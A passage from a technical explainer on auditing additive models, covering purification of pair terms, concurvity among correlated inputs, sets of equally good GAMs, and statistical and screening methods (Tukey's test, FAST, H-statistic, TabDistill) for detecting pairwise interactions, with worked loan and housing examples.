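Every row and column of the pair term now averages zero. Each curve averages 0.5, and moving both averages into the constant raises it from −3.0 to −2.0. The credit-use curve then takes the values −0.5 and +0.5, and the late-payment curve −0.75 and +0.75. A borrower with a late payment and high use still scores $-2.0 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 = -0.5$. The pair term has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.25, but its four-point difference is still 1.0.

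One pass over the rows and one over the columns were enough because the two inputs are independent under the weights. If the inputs are correlated, correcting the columns disturbs the rows again, so both passes must be repeated. Lengerich and colleagues state that the amount still to be moved, $M$, halves with each iteration and so falls below any tolerance $\epsilon$ within $\log_2(M_0/\epsilon)$ iterations. In their simulations, almost all of it moved in the first iteration.

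Convergence is slower than that when the inputs are strongly correlated. In a symmetric two-by-two table whose inputs have correlation $\rho$, each pass leaves a fraction $\rho$ of what the previous pass left. If 40% of borrowers have neither risk factor, 40% have both, and 10% have each one alone, the correlation is 0.6 and successive corrections to the loan table are 0.16, 0.096 and 0.058. At a correlation of 0.9, getting below 1% of the original amount takes 44 passes, compared with 7 if each pass halved what was left. The algorithm still reaches the right answer, but the auditor should stop it when the averages are close enough to zero rather than after a fixed number of passes.

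### What changed in trained models

Lengerich and colleagues purified two kinds of tree model, a GA2M and XGBoost with two levels of splits. The GA2M's training fits the curves first and adds pair terms only to the remaining error. XGBoost's training does not prioritize curves over pairs, so purification had more to move from the pair terms into the curves.

On the Californian house prices, the XGBoost model's heatmap for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean because it mixed the interaction with the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas. After purification, the heatmap no longer placed that property in the ocean.

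In models predicting deaths in intensive care, purification hardly changed the GA2M's curve for age. The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measure that appears in many of the pair terms, changed noticeably even in the GA2M. Some purified curves were more jagged than the originals. Since purification doesn't change the model's predictions, the jaggedness must already have been in the heatmaps, where it is harder to see.

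The team trained models to imitate the COMPAS score, which Rudin discusses, and to predict actual reoffending. Many main effects that XGBoost learned directly had the opposite sign from those in the other models. The purified pairwise XGBoost model agreed much more closely with the others.

Purification can also change the conclusion of an experiment. An earlier study tested random forests on five simulated patterns of genetic interaction, including "interaction only" and "synergistic", and concluded that forests are not good at learning interactions. The patterns' formulas looked very different, but after purification four of the five contained an interaction of the same size, and the main effects in the synergistic pattern were three times as large as those in the interaction-only pattern. Lengerich and colleagues therefore interpreted the results as evidence that forests find interactions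 more readily when the inputs also have strong main effects.

### Different populations, different curves

The purified terms depend on the weights. Suppose that only 20% of borrowers have high credit use, with late payments still equally common in both groups. Purifying the same loan model then gives a different set of terms:

| | All four kinds equally common | 20% with high credit use |
|---|---|---|
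| Constant | −2.0 | −2.3 |
| Late payment: no, yes | −0.75, +0.75 | −0.6, +0.6 |
| Credit use: low, high | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.2, +0.8 |
| Pair term for both together | +0.25 | +0.4 |
| Score with both | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The gap between the two values for late payment is 1.5 in the first population and 1.2 in the second. In this model, a late payment adds 1.0 at low credit use and 2.0 at high use. With independent inputs, the purified main effect is the average of those two numbers, weighted by the share of borrowers at each level of use. If a late payment still added 1.0 at low use but subtracted 1.0 at high use, the main effect would be +0.6 where 20% of borrowers have high use and −0.6 where 80% do.

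Researchers disagree on which weights to use. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) notes that the decomposition depends on this choice and uses the distribution of the observed data. Lengerich and colleagues regard the true distribution as correct but, because it is unknown, compare three estimates: equal weights, the observed frequencies and a mixture of the two. The strength of the main effects in their COMPAS models varied considerably across the three estimates. *SCAN* treats the inputs as independent and multiplies their separate distributions, which keeps the calculation simple but gives weight to combinations that may never occur.

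The choice of weights matters even within a single dataset. In the earlier example, 40% of borrowers have neither risk factor and 40% have both. Multiplying the two factors' separate distributions gives all four cells equal weight, so the pair term is either 0.25 or −0.25. With the actual frequencies, it is +0.1 for borrowers with neither factor or both, and −0.4 for those with exactly one. An auditor comparing two models' heatmaps needs to know that both used the same weights.

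A model's purified description goes out of date when the model scores people who differ from those in its training data, even if the model itself is unchanged. Suppose the lender trains the model in a market where 20% of borrowers have high credit use, then moves into one where 80% do. The average effect of a late payment rises from 1.2 to 1.8. The auditor can purify the model again with weights from the new market, which requires the applicants' inputs but no retraining or outcomes. The auditor can also report the effect separately for each group, because 1.0 at low use and 2.0 at high use are correct in both markets.

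### When different functions fit the same data

Every rewriting so far has kept the function the same for all inputs. Correlated inputs allow something worse, namely different functions that agree only where there are data. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect *concurvity* as the case where some functions of the individual inputs, not all of them zero, add up with a constant to zero at every data point. It extends the familiar problem of collinear inputs from straight lines to curves. In practice it is enough that a function $h_i$ of one input is close to a sum of functions of the others, $h_i(x_i) \approx \sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x_j)$. As Zhang and colleagues point out, any multiple $\Delta$ of it can then move between the curves:

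$$\sum_d f_d(x_d) \approx \big[f_i(x_i) + \Delta h_i(x_i)\big] + \sum_{j \neq i} \big[f_j(x_j) - \Delta h_j(x_j)\big]$$

Suppose a dataset of houses contains two inputs, rooms ($x_1$) and bedrooms ($x_2$), whose standardised values equal each other in every house. A model that outputs $x_1$ and a model that outputs $3x_1 - 2x_2$ then make identical predictions on the whole dataset. Both are exactly additive and in purified form, so neither the four-point test nor purification reveals a problem. But for a new house with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, one predicts 1 and the other predicts 3. A change in the population can therefore alter a model's accuracy as well as its description.

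Zhang and colleagues show how little accuracy does to settle such cases. They generated data with seven inputs and the outcome

$$Y = 2X_1^2 + X_5^3 + 2\sin(X_6) + \text{noise}$$

where $X_5$ is itself $X_3^2$ plus a small amount of noise. A function of $X_3$ close to $X_3^6$ can therefore take the place of $X_5^3$. They trained NAMs on three sets of inputs, with five random starts each:

| Inputs | Test error (root mean squared) |
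|---|---|
| All seven | 0.5205 ± 0.0096 |
| $X_1, X_5, X_6$ | 0.5281 ± 0.0123 |
| $X_1, X_3, X_6$ | 0.5387 ± 0.0092 |

The noise alone accounts for an error of about 0.5. The set with the wrong input, $X_3$, does worse than the set with the right one by 0.0106, about as much as the results vary between random starts. Someone who did not know the formula could easily have chosen $X_3$.

Different methods may produce similar curves partly because they share a bias, so their agreement is limited evidence that the data determine those curves. Di Cecco fitted the house prices in four ways, including a NAM, backfitting and boosted one-split trees. The curves nearly coincided where there were many houses and diverged in the sparse tails. Di Cecco suggests that if two methods give different curves where data are plentiful, at least one of them has not finished training. But average rooms and average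 bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8 in this dataset, and Di Cecco concedes that the curves for such inputs may agree partly because all the methods favour smooth functions. By the same argument, two fully trained methods with different biases could give different curves for rooms and bedrooms. In a wider comparison of training algorithms, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that equally accurate GAMs can have different or even contradictory curves.

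Interactions suffer from the same problem. Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, study a model of time series in which one input's contribution is multiplied by "gates", positive functions of other inputs. If two gate inputs always move together, so that $x_2 = \alpha x_1$, then

$$e^{ax_1} \cdot e^{bx_2} = e^{(a + \alpha b)x_1}$$

and the data determine only the sum $a + \alpha b$. The model may attribute the whole interaction to $x_1$, the whole of it to $x_2$, or any mixture, and collecting more data of the same kind will not help.

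Kuskova and colleagues propose one check before training and one after. Before training, the analyst computes the effective rank of the candidate inputs from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of their covariance matrix:

$$r = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio of the inputs' correlation matrix measures the effective number of directions in which the data vary. For two standardised inputs with correlation $\rho$ it equals $2/(1+\rho^2)$, which is 2 when they are uncorrelated and about 1.1 at a correlation of 0.9. After training, the analyst refits the model from a different random start and checks whether the same inputs appear in the interaction.

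In air-quality data from four sites in Beijing, the effective rank was high, and the fitted model showed at every site that temperature changes the effect of nitrogen dioxide on ozone, as textbook chemistry predicts. The rank was also high in a panel of development indicators, but one run showed that investment changes the effect of resource wealth on growth, while the other showed that openness to trade does. The researchers had predicted investment in advance but concluded that they had no reliable evidence of an interaction. Disagreement between runs is good evidence that the data do not support the reported interaction, at least with that model and that amount of data. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data do support it, because two runs of the same program can make the same mistake.

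### Penalising correlated curves

Siems and colleagues try to prevent concurvity during training. They add to the prediction error $\lambda$ times the average correlation between the fitted curves:

$$R = \frac{1}{p(p-1)/2} \sum_{i=1}^{p} \sum_{j=i+1}^{p} \big|\text{Corr}\big(f_i(X_i), f_j(X_j)\big)\big|$$

Here $p$ is the number of inputs and each correlation is computed over the data. If all the curves are exactly uncorrelated, perfect concurvity among them is impossible, because no nonzero combination of uncorrelated curves can cancel. The penalty has little effect when the inputs are independent, since their curves are then already uncorrelated.

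In one test the outcome was equal to $X_1$, and a second input $X_2$ was irrelevant. When $X_1$ and $X_2$ were identical, an ordinary NAM used both, while a penalised one used only one, which could be either. When their correlation was 0.9, the penalised NAM usually used $X_1$. A second test compared 60 NAMs trained with the penalty and 60 trained without it on Californian house prices. The penalty raised the average error from about 0.58 to 0.64, but the importance of each input varied less from run to run. Without the penalty, the curves for households and population largely cancelled each other out, and with it both inputs made small contributions. The curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other inputs, stayed the same.

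The penalty makes each model easier to read, but the choice between two interchangeable inputs remains arbitrary. For pairs such as latitude and longitude, importance tended to cluster around two values, as expected if some runs favour one input and some the other.

Zhang and colleagues object that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other. They used the function

$$f(x) = \min(x_1, x_2) - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2$$

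with a correlation of 0.9 between the inputs. A stronger penalty made the fitted curves less correlated, but a nonlinear relationship between them remained, so the separate contribution of each input was still hard to make out. They suggest a penalty on dependence of any kind. An experiment by Siems and colleagues themselves supports this objection. Their inputs were a normally distributed number $Z$ and its absolute value $|Z|$, which are uncorrelated even though one determines the other. The penalty reduced the correlation between the two curves from 0.92 to −0.03, but one fitted curve then looked like the absolute value of the other.

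In their example, Zhang and colleagues describe the individual effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$ as sloping downwards, because of the terms $-0.1x_1$ and $-0.1x_2$, but this slope depends on how the function is written. Since $\min(x_1,x_2)$ equals $\frac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2) - \frac{1}{2}|x_1 - x_2|$, purification would add an upward slope of 0.5 to each curve. The purified main effects would rise overall, with a slope of about 0.4 apart from a symmetric bend.

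### Looking at all the good models at once

A different response is to stop looking for a single right model. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, describe all the GAMs that are nearly as good as the best one. They divide each input into bins, so that every curve is a staircase and a whole model is a list $\omega$ of step heights. The set consists of all the lists whose loss (prediction error plus penalties for complexity) stays below a limit, for example 1% above the lowest possible loss. For fixed bins they approximate this set by the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it:

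$$(\omega - \omega_c)^{T} Q\, (\omega - \omega_c) \le 1$$

where $\omega_c$ is the centre and the matrix $Q$ determines the shape. A long axis of the ellipsoid is a direction in which the curves can change a lot while accuracy hardly suffers, and concurvity produces such directions.

With the ellipsoid, questions about all the good models become optimisation problems that a computer can solve quickly. One question is how low and how high an input's importance can be across these models. In a diabetes dataset, glucose was the most important input in every good model. Another is whether a particular feature of a curve appears in every good model. The curve for blood pressure in the same dataset had a jump near 60, but a 0.04-second search found a good model in which the curve fell throughout.

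In a model of deaths in intensive care, the curve for a measure of how well the lungs supply oxygen had a deep dip near 330. Zhong and colleagues drew 10,000 models from the ellipsoid. The curve jumped downwards at that point in 7,012 of them and upwards in some of the others. Only about 0.012% of the data fell in that bin, so the height of the step had almost no effect on the loss. The 70% share depends on the penalties, the bins and the limit on the loss as well as on the patients, so it is not the probability that the dip is real.

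Zhang and colleagues think showing experts several such models is currently the best compromise. They add that a single stable model may be enough for automating decisions, but that someone who wants to understand the data should not rely on one set of inputs. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge there may be far more possible sets of bins than a person could take in.

### What remains exact

None of this makes the fitted sum a less accurate description of its model. If a company deploys $3x_1 - 2x_2$, raising the first input by 1 while holding the second fixed raises the output by exactly 3, even if the company could have deployed $x_1$ with the same accuracy. An auditor can also report with certainty that the NAM Zhang and colleagues trained on $X_1$, $X_3$ and $X_6$ does not use $X_5$. But the auditor would be wrong to conclude that $X_5$ has no effect on the outcome, since the formula that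 generated the data contains it.

If a company replaces $3x_1 - 2x_2$ with $x_1$ in its model, the curve for the first input becomes much flatter, but predictions for houses like those in the file do not change. An auditor comparing the two versions should purify both with the same weights, then compare the combined contribution of correlated inputs over real cases, because the data determine that sum far better than each input's separate contribution.

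The auditor also should not remove two large curves that cancel. One may belong to a suppressor, an input that is useful mainly because it offsets part of another input's curve. The cancellation is a property of the deployed model, and it fails for a house with many rooms and few bedrooms.

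## Testing which pairs of inputs interact

Purification determines how to read the pair terms in a model, but a GA2M has terms only for the pairs that its builder selected. To find out whether the outcome also depends on some other pair, an auditor has to compare inputs with recorded outcomes. Statistical tests for this are designed to have a known rate of false alarms. Machine-learning methods usually rank the pairs instead, which is much faster.

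### Tests for a single pair

A statistical test starts with a *null hypothesis*, here some version of "these two inputs do not interact". The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a departure from it at least as large as the one in the data if the null hypothesis were true. Analysts commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%.

Tukey's test of additivity applies to a table with one outcome per cell. Suppose a researcher records the yield of a crop for each combination of three fertilisers and three soils:

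| | Soil A | Soil B | Soil C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser 1 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Fertiliser 2 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Fertiliser 3 | 8 | 11 | 14 |

A separate interaction for every cell would fit these nine numbers exactly and leave nothing from which to estimate the noise. Tukey's model therefore allows just one extra number, $\lambda$:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \lambda\,\alpha_i\beta_j + \text{noise}$$

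The overall mean $\mu$ is 10, the row effects $\alpha_i$ are −1, 0 and +1, and the column effects $\beta_j$ are −2, 0 and +2. Without $\lambda$, the model misses each corner of the table by 1. For instance, it predicts 7 at the top left and 13 at the bottom right. Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ corrects all four corners. In a real table some error would remain, and the test compares the squared error that $\lambda$ removes with the squared error that remains.

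The null hypothesis is $\lambda = 0$, and rejecting it means that the departure from additivity at least partly follows the product of the row and column effects. The test can miss departures of other shapes. For example, in an XOR table all rows have the same average and so do all columns, so every $\alpha_i\beta_j$ is zero and the interaction term $\lambda\alpha_i\beta_j$ is zero for any value of $\lambda$.

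With more data, an analyst can fit the model with and without a general function of the pair and compare the two fits. The null hypothesis is that $f_{ij} = 0$, given the other terms in the model. The R package mgcv builds such functions from splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces. It multiplies each building block for one input by each building block for the other, so four blocks per input give 16 products. According to mgcv's *te* documentation page, `ti` terms exclude the main effects from these products. A test of `ti(x,z)` in a model that also contains `ti(x)` and `ti(z)` is therefore a test of the interaction alone. A test of the whole surface, including main effects, could reject its null hypothesis just because one input affects the output on its own.

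The p-values for such terms are approximate. Fitting penalises wiggly functions, so a term with 16 coefficients may have only as much freedom as one with five. *On p-values for smooth components of an extended generalized additive model* (Wood, 2013) proposes a test that compares the fitted function with its estimated uncertainty and needs no second fit. Wood warns that the test's rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the function may differ from zero, must be chosen carefully. Comparing two fitted models is riskier. Wood explained on the R mailing list in 2012 that the p-values from such a comparison are reasonable if unpenalised terms with about the same freedom could approximate each smooth term well. Otherwise the p-values are likely to be much too small, and an analyst who relies on them may report interactions that do not exist.

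Even a correct p-value does not prove that the pair interacts. Suppose the outcome depends on $x_1^2$ and the model contains only a straight line for $x_1$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, then $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$ have a correlation of about 0.95. The pair term will fit the curve that the straight line misses, and the test will reject the null hypothesis although $x_2$ has no effect.

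Sperlich, Tjøstheim and Yang (2002), in *Nonparametric Estimation and Testing of Interaction in Additive Models*, avoid choosing a formula for the curves. They first estimate the expected outcome $m(x)$ by local smoothing, which predicts each case from similar cases. Averaging $m$ over all inputs except $x_i$ and $x_j$ gives a surface $F_{ij}$, and averaging over all except one gives curves $F_i$ and $F_j$. The interaction is what remains:

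$$\tilde f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) = F_{ij}(x_i,x_j) - F_i(x_i) - F_j(x_j) + E[m(x)]$$

Both tests have the null hypothesis that one particular pair of inputs, $i$ and $j$, does not interact. The first test statistic is a weighted average of $\tilde f_{ij}^{\,2}$. The second uses the squared mixed derivative of $F_{ij}$, which is zero everywhere if the pair does not interact.

The textbook formula for the distribution of these statistics is inaccurate unless the sample is very large, so Sperlich and colleagues simulate the distribution with a "wild bootstrap". In the working-paper version, they fit the model without the interaction and randomly alter each case's residual, the difference between its outcome and its prediction, while preserving the residual's typical size. They then add the altered residuals back to the predictions, which produces a new dataset in which the null hypothesis is true. Computing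 the statistic on many such datasets shows how large it gets by chance.

Sperlich and colleagues applied both tests to livestock production on Wisconsin farms, with five inputs. With wide smoothing windows, neither test found an interaction in any pair. With narrow windows, the first test singled out family labour with miscellaneous inputs, such as repairs and rent, while the second singled out medium-term assets with each of those two inputs. They conclude that a weak interaction exists and that family labour is part of it. They add that some of the fitted surfaces do not look multiplicative, so a test for multiplicative interaction, such as Tukey's, could easily have missed them. An auditor who reads "no significant interaction" in such a report should ask which window widths the analyst tried.

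### How FAST ranks all the pairs

Fitting a full surface for every pair is slow when there are many inputs. The screening method of Lou and colleagues, FAST, fits a very crude surface to each pair instead:

1. Fit a model with single-input terms only, and compute its residuals.
2. For one pair of inputs, choose a cut point on each. The two cuts divide the cases into four quadrants.
3. Predict the average residual in each quadrant and record how much this reduces the squared error.
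4. Try all combinations of cut points and keep the largest reduction as the pair's score.
5. Do the same for every pair and rank the pairs by score.

If quadrant $r$ contains $n_r$ cases whose residuals add up to $S_r$, the reduction in squared error is

$$\sum_r \frac{S_r^2}{n_r}$$

Suppose a lender models its losses, in thousands of dollars, on 900 loans. Credit use and length of credit history each have three bands, and each combination contains 100 loans. After fitting the single-input terms, the lender adds up the residuals in each combination:

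| | Low use | Medium use | High use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | −10 | −20 | +30 |
| Medium history | +4 | +8 | −12 |
| Long history | +6 | +12 | −18 |

Every row and column adds up to zero because the single-input terms have already accounted for the averages. One possible choice is to separate short histories from the rest and high use from the rest. The quadrant for short history and high use then has 100 loans and a total of +30. The other quadrants have 200 loans and −30, 200 loans and −30, and 400 loans and +30. The reduction is

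$$\frac{900}{100} + \frac{900}{200} + \frac{900}{200} + \frac{900}{400} = 20.25$$

The other three combinations of cuts give 7.29, 2.25 and 0.81, so this pair's score is 20.25. If the squared residuals add up to 180, the crude surface removes about 11% of the remaining error.

FAST is quick because it stores running totals for each input instead of going back to the data for each cut. With these totals, it can compute the total for one quadrant and get the other three by subtraction. The work per pair grows with the number of cases plus the square of the number of bands.

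Lou and colleagues tested FAST on a made-up formula with ten inputs, where 11 of the 45 possible pairs interact. With 10,000 cases, FAST ranked ten of the interacting pairs at the top but placed the last one, which has a weak effect, below a pair that does not interact. Two slower methods ranked all 11 correctly: a significance test in a model containing every pair, and Grove. Grove trains one ensemble of trees freely and another that cannot combine the two inputs being tested, then compares their errors. FAST took about 10 seconds, mostly to fit the single-input terms, while Grove took almost a week.

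The ranking's accuracy depends heavily on the amount of data. On random formulas with ten inputs and a million cases, FAST usually ranked every true pair above every false one. With 100 inputs and 4,950 pairs, it needed at least a million cases to reach an average precision above 0.7 (1 is a perfect ranking), and it did badly when there were fewer cases than pairs.

Correlated inputs also produce false pairs. Lou and colleagues gave an irrelevant input a correlation of 0.95 with $x_1$, which interacts with $x_2$. FAST could then select $x_2$ and the irrelevant input as a pair. The false term shrank as the full model trained, because the model also included the true pair, which explained the same variation better. If FAST had left out the true pair, the model would have had no better term to replace the false one.

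Better predictions are weak evidence that a method chose the right pairs. On a web-search dataset with more than 9,000 possible pairs, Lou and colleagues added 1,000 pairs at random, and the error fell from 0.75 to 0.73. Adding the 1,000 pairs that FAST ranked highest also reduced it to 0.73.

Current software returns no p-values with the ranking. InterpretML's documentation for *measure_interactions* describes the output as a list of pairs in order of decreasing strength, so some pair comes first even when the data are pure noise. GUIDE, an older method that Lou and colleagues describe, does give a p-value. It cuts both inputs at their medians and counts the positive and negative residuals in each quadrant. Its null hypothesis is that the sign of a residual is independent of the quadrant. Lou and colleagues found GUIDE less powerful than FAST, probably in part because its cuts are fixed.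 In the loan table, the best cuts isolate a ninth of the loans and are far from the medians.

### Finding pairs in a trained model

Another approach is to train an unrestricted model and examine which inputs it combines. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic does this with *partial dependence*, the model's average prediction when an analyst fixes one or two inputs and lets the others vary over the data. Lou and colleagues give the formula as

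$$H_{ij}^2 = \frac{\sum_k \big[F_{ij}(x_{ki},x_{kj}) - F_i(x_{ki}) - F_j(x_{kj})\big]^2}{\sum_k F_{ij}(x_{ki},x_{kj})^2}$$

where $k$ runs over the cases and each $F$ is a partial dependence function, shifted to average zero. In the purified loan model with all four kinds of borrower equally common, the late-payment curve is ±0.75, the credit-use curve ±0.5 and the pair term ±0.25. So

$$H^2 = \frac{0.25^2}{0.75^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.25^2} \approx 0.07$$

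and the interaction accounts for 7% of the variation that the two inputs produce together.

$H$ describes the model, so it is zero for every pair in a model without pair terms, however strongly the inputs interact in the data. Because $H$ is a ratio, it equals 1 even for a tiny interaction if the two inputs have no main effects. Partial dependence relies on artificial combinations of inputs, so $H$ can reflect the model's behaviour where there are hardly any cases. In Lou and colleagues' test with 11 true pairs, rankings by $H$ were clearly less accurate than those from FAST.

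Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) look inside the network instead, in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*. But a unit that receives two inputs does not prove that they interact. Take a network with two hidden units, both connected to $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$\max(0,\,x_1+x_2) - \max(0,\,-x_1-x_2) = x_1 + x_2$$

Each unit mixes the inputs but the output is exactly additive, so an auditor should confirm any pair found in the weights with the four-point difference. Counting which inputs occur together in decision trees has a similar weakness. Lou and colleagues found that these counts did not correlate well with the true interactions.

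Kishimoto and colleagues select pairs during training. The user sets the number of two-input functions. Each of a function's two slots starts with a mixture of all the inputs and settles on one, much as the trees in NODE-GAM do. This makes pair terms practical for data with hundreds or thousands of inputs. But 500 inputs form 124,750 pairs, and a model with 500 two-input functions leaves out more than 99% of them without testing them one by one, so a pair's absence is very weak evidence that the two inputs do not interact.

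*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest method, TabDistill. It uses TabPFN, a network trained on a large number of synthetic tables, which makes predictions for a new table without further training. TabDistill hides different subsets of each case's inputs, records how TabPFN's prediction changes, and fits a short formula to the changes. The interactions that appear in the formulas for the most cases become terms in a GAM.

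Jia and colleagues ranked nine methods by the accuracy of the resulting GAM on 79 datasets, each with fewer than ten inputs and 2,000 cases. With a single interaction, TabDistill had an average rank of 1.82 on the regression tasks, compared with 3.56 for FAST. FAST did slightly better on AUROC, a measure of classification accuracy, when the models had five or six interactions. Seven of the nine methods were versions of TabDistill, and average ranks don't show how large the differences in accuracy were. TabDistill's choices were also more stable. Of the interactions it selected with 300 samples, 88% matched those it selected with 500, compared with 59% for FAST.

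Stability across runs is limited evidence here because every run uses the same pretrained network. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that TabDistill inherits that network's biases and may pass on spurious interactions.

### True pairs that FAST missed

Simulations show how screening fails, because the researcher knows which pairs are real. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models*, generated data with 30 inputs, of which ten affected the outcome. They compared the explainable boosting machine (EBM) and GAMI-Net, which both select pairs with FAST, with their own GAMI-Tree. GAMI-Tree screens pairs with small trees that fit bent lines instead of constants, and it screens again after fitting the first set of pairs. These are the test errors for 500,000 cases, where the noise alone contributes 0.25 and the relevant inputs have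 correlations of 0.5:

| Interactions in the data | GAMI-Tree | GAMI-Net | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight pairs of various shapes | 0.259 | 0.308 | 0.354 |
| Four pairs, two with sine waves | 0.270 | 0.443 | 0.457 |

In the data with eight true pairs, EBM and GAMI-Net each missed two, even though each could include ten pairs. This happened with both 50,000 and 500,000 cases. Both models found all eight when the inputs were uncorrelated.

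Correlation weakens an interaction because the single-input curves absorb part of it. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal inputs with correlation $\rho$, the best sum of two curves leaves

$$\left(\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+\rho^2}\right)^2$$

of the variance of $x_1x_2$ unexplained. This share is 1 when the inputs are uncorrelated, 0.36 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.01 at a correlation of 0.9. At the same time, correlation creates stand-ins for the strong pairs, as in Lou and colleagues' experiment, and these took up places in the top ten. GAMI-Tree missed the same two pairs in its first round. Its second round found them, because by then the model had accounted for the strong pairs and their stand-ins had lost their signal.

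The sine waves were hard for a different reason. Suppose the residual alternates between +1 and −1 on a four-by-four checkerboard. If both cuts go through the middle, each quadrant contains as many +1s as −1s, and FAST detects no interaction. The best cuts isolate a single corner square and remove only a ninth of the error, whereas the best cuts on a two-by-two board would remove all of it. Hu and colleagues included the sine waves because they expected them to be difficult for FAST, so the result shows that such failures happen but not how common they are. The coarse cuts did not always cause failure, either. With uncorrelated inputs and 500,000 cases, the errors of EBM and GAMI-Net on the sine-wave data fell to about 0.26.

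In real data, the true interactions are unknown, but different methods can disagree about which pairs interact. Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, predicted which of a million home loans would run into trouble. A version of GAMI-Tree ranked the combination of unemployment rate and credit score, which the researchers considered sensible from experience, among its top four pairs. EBM did not select it. Several of EBM's pairs involved an indicator of late delinquency that applied to only 0.2% of the observations. The two models were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.856 and 0.853.

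### Why the heredity rule discards an XOR

Some methods narrow the set of candidate pairs before screening them. GAMI-Net considers a pair only if at least one of its inputs has kept its single-input term, a rule called *heredity*. The rule keeps models small and is based on the assumption that inputs which interact usually also matter individually.

A pure XOR violates this expectation. Suppose a machine fails whenever exactly one of two valves is open, and each valve is open half the time, independently of the other. Half the machines fail whether the first valve is open or closed. The same is true of the second valve, so both curves are flat. GAMI-Net removes them because they contribute nothing, and the heredity rule then excludes the pair. FAST would find the pair easily, because all the residuals are +0.5 or −0.5 and four quadrants predict every one of them exactly. But GAMI-Net uses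 FAST to score only the pairs that pass the heredity rule.

This example requires a nearly exact balance. If the second valve were open only 30% of the time, machines with the first valve open would fail 70% of the time and the others 30%. The model would then keep the first valve's curve, and therefore the pair. Still, Lou and colleagues' results suggest that strong single effects are an unreliable guide to interactions. On a telecommunications dataset, they chose 1,000 pairs by the product of the inputs' single-term weights and got an error of 11.61, compared with 11.37 for random pairs and 10.59 for pairs chosen by FAST. An auditor who finds a heredity rule in the training code can run FAST once on all the pairs, including those whose inputs the model dropped.

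### Many pairs and rare combinations

With 50 inputs there are 1,225 pairs. If none of them interact and an analyst tests each at the 5% level, about 61 will look significant on average, even if the tests depend on each other. The smallest of 1,225 independent p-values would typically be around 0.001, so an analyst who picks the strongest pair and reports its p-value as though it were the only test has given very little evidence that the pair interacts.

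The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here 5% becomes 0.004%, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The correction also reduces *power*, the probability of detecting an interaction that exists. To keep the power at 80%, the analyst needs about three times as much data as for a single test. Alternatively, the analyst can rank the pairs on one half of the data and test only the top ten on the other half, at a less strict threshold of 0.5%. This protects against false alarms but cannot rule out interactions in the 1,215 untested pairs.

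Rare combinations are a harder problem. Take two independent yes-or-no inputs, each present in 1% of 10,000 cases. They should occur together in one case, and there is a 37% chance that they never do. The standard error of the four-cell difference, the usual measure of its uncertainty, is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{11}} + \frac{1}{n_{10}} + \frac{1}{n_{01}} + \frac{1}{n_{00}}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and the $n$s are the numbers of cases in the cells. The smallest cell dominates the sum. To detect an interaction half as large as $\sigma$ with 80% power at the 5% level, an analyst needs about 500 cases if each input is present half the time, and about 320,000 if each is present 1% of the time. With the Bonferroni correction for 1,225 pairs, the second number rises to about a million.

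FAST's scoring also makes rare interactions harder to find, because it scores pairs by the total reduction in error. An interaction of 2.0 that affects one case in 10,000 reduces the average squared error by 0.0004. A negligible interaction that moves every case up or down by 0.02 reduces it by the same amount. InterpretML also requires at least two cases on each side of a split by default, so a combination that occurs once cannot form its own quadrant. An auditor concerned about a specific rare combination, such as two drugs that few patients take together, should name it in advance and test it separately. If the data contain too few such patients, the auditor will need to collect more data or rely on medical knowledge.

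### Reporting that no interaction was found

A low place in a ranking shows that other pairs reduced the error more. It does not show that a pair has no interaction, and neither does a p-value above 5%. Suppose an auditor of 10,000 cases reports two pairs as "not significant", with noise of standard deviation 1:

| | Both inputs common (50% each) | Both inputs rare (1% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with both | 2,500 | 1 |
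| Estimated interaction | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.05 to 0.11 | −1.4 to 2.6 |
| Smallest effect detectable with 80% power, one test | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| The same, corrected for 1,225 tests | 0.20 | 5.0 |

If the auditor decided beforehand that interactions below 0.2 do not matter, the data support the claim that the common pair has no important interaction. The estimate for the rare pair depends entirely on a single case, and the data are compatible with a harmful interaction, a protective one or none.

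A report of "no interaction found" should give the estimated effect with its confidence interval, the number of cases in the smallest joint cell, the smallest effect that the test could reliably detect, and the correction for the number of pairs tested. For continuous inputs, the auditor can count the cases in the region where the interaction would matter, such as high credit use with a short credit history. The report should list any rule that excluded pairs before testing and state the scale used, because an interaction in probabilities may vanish in log-odds. Where inputs are strongly correlated, it should name the group of inputs whose effects cannot be separated using the data.

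## Looking for combinations of three or more inputs

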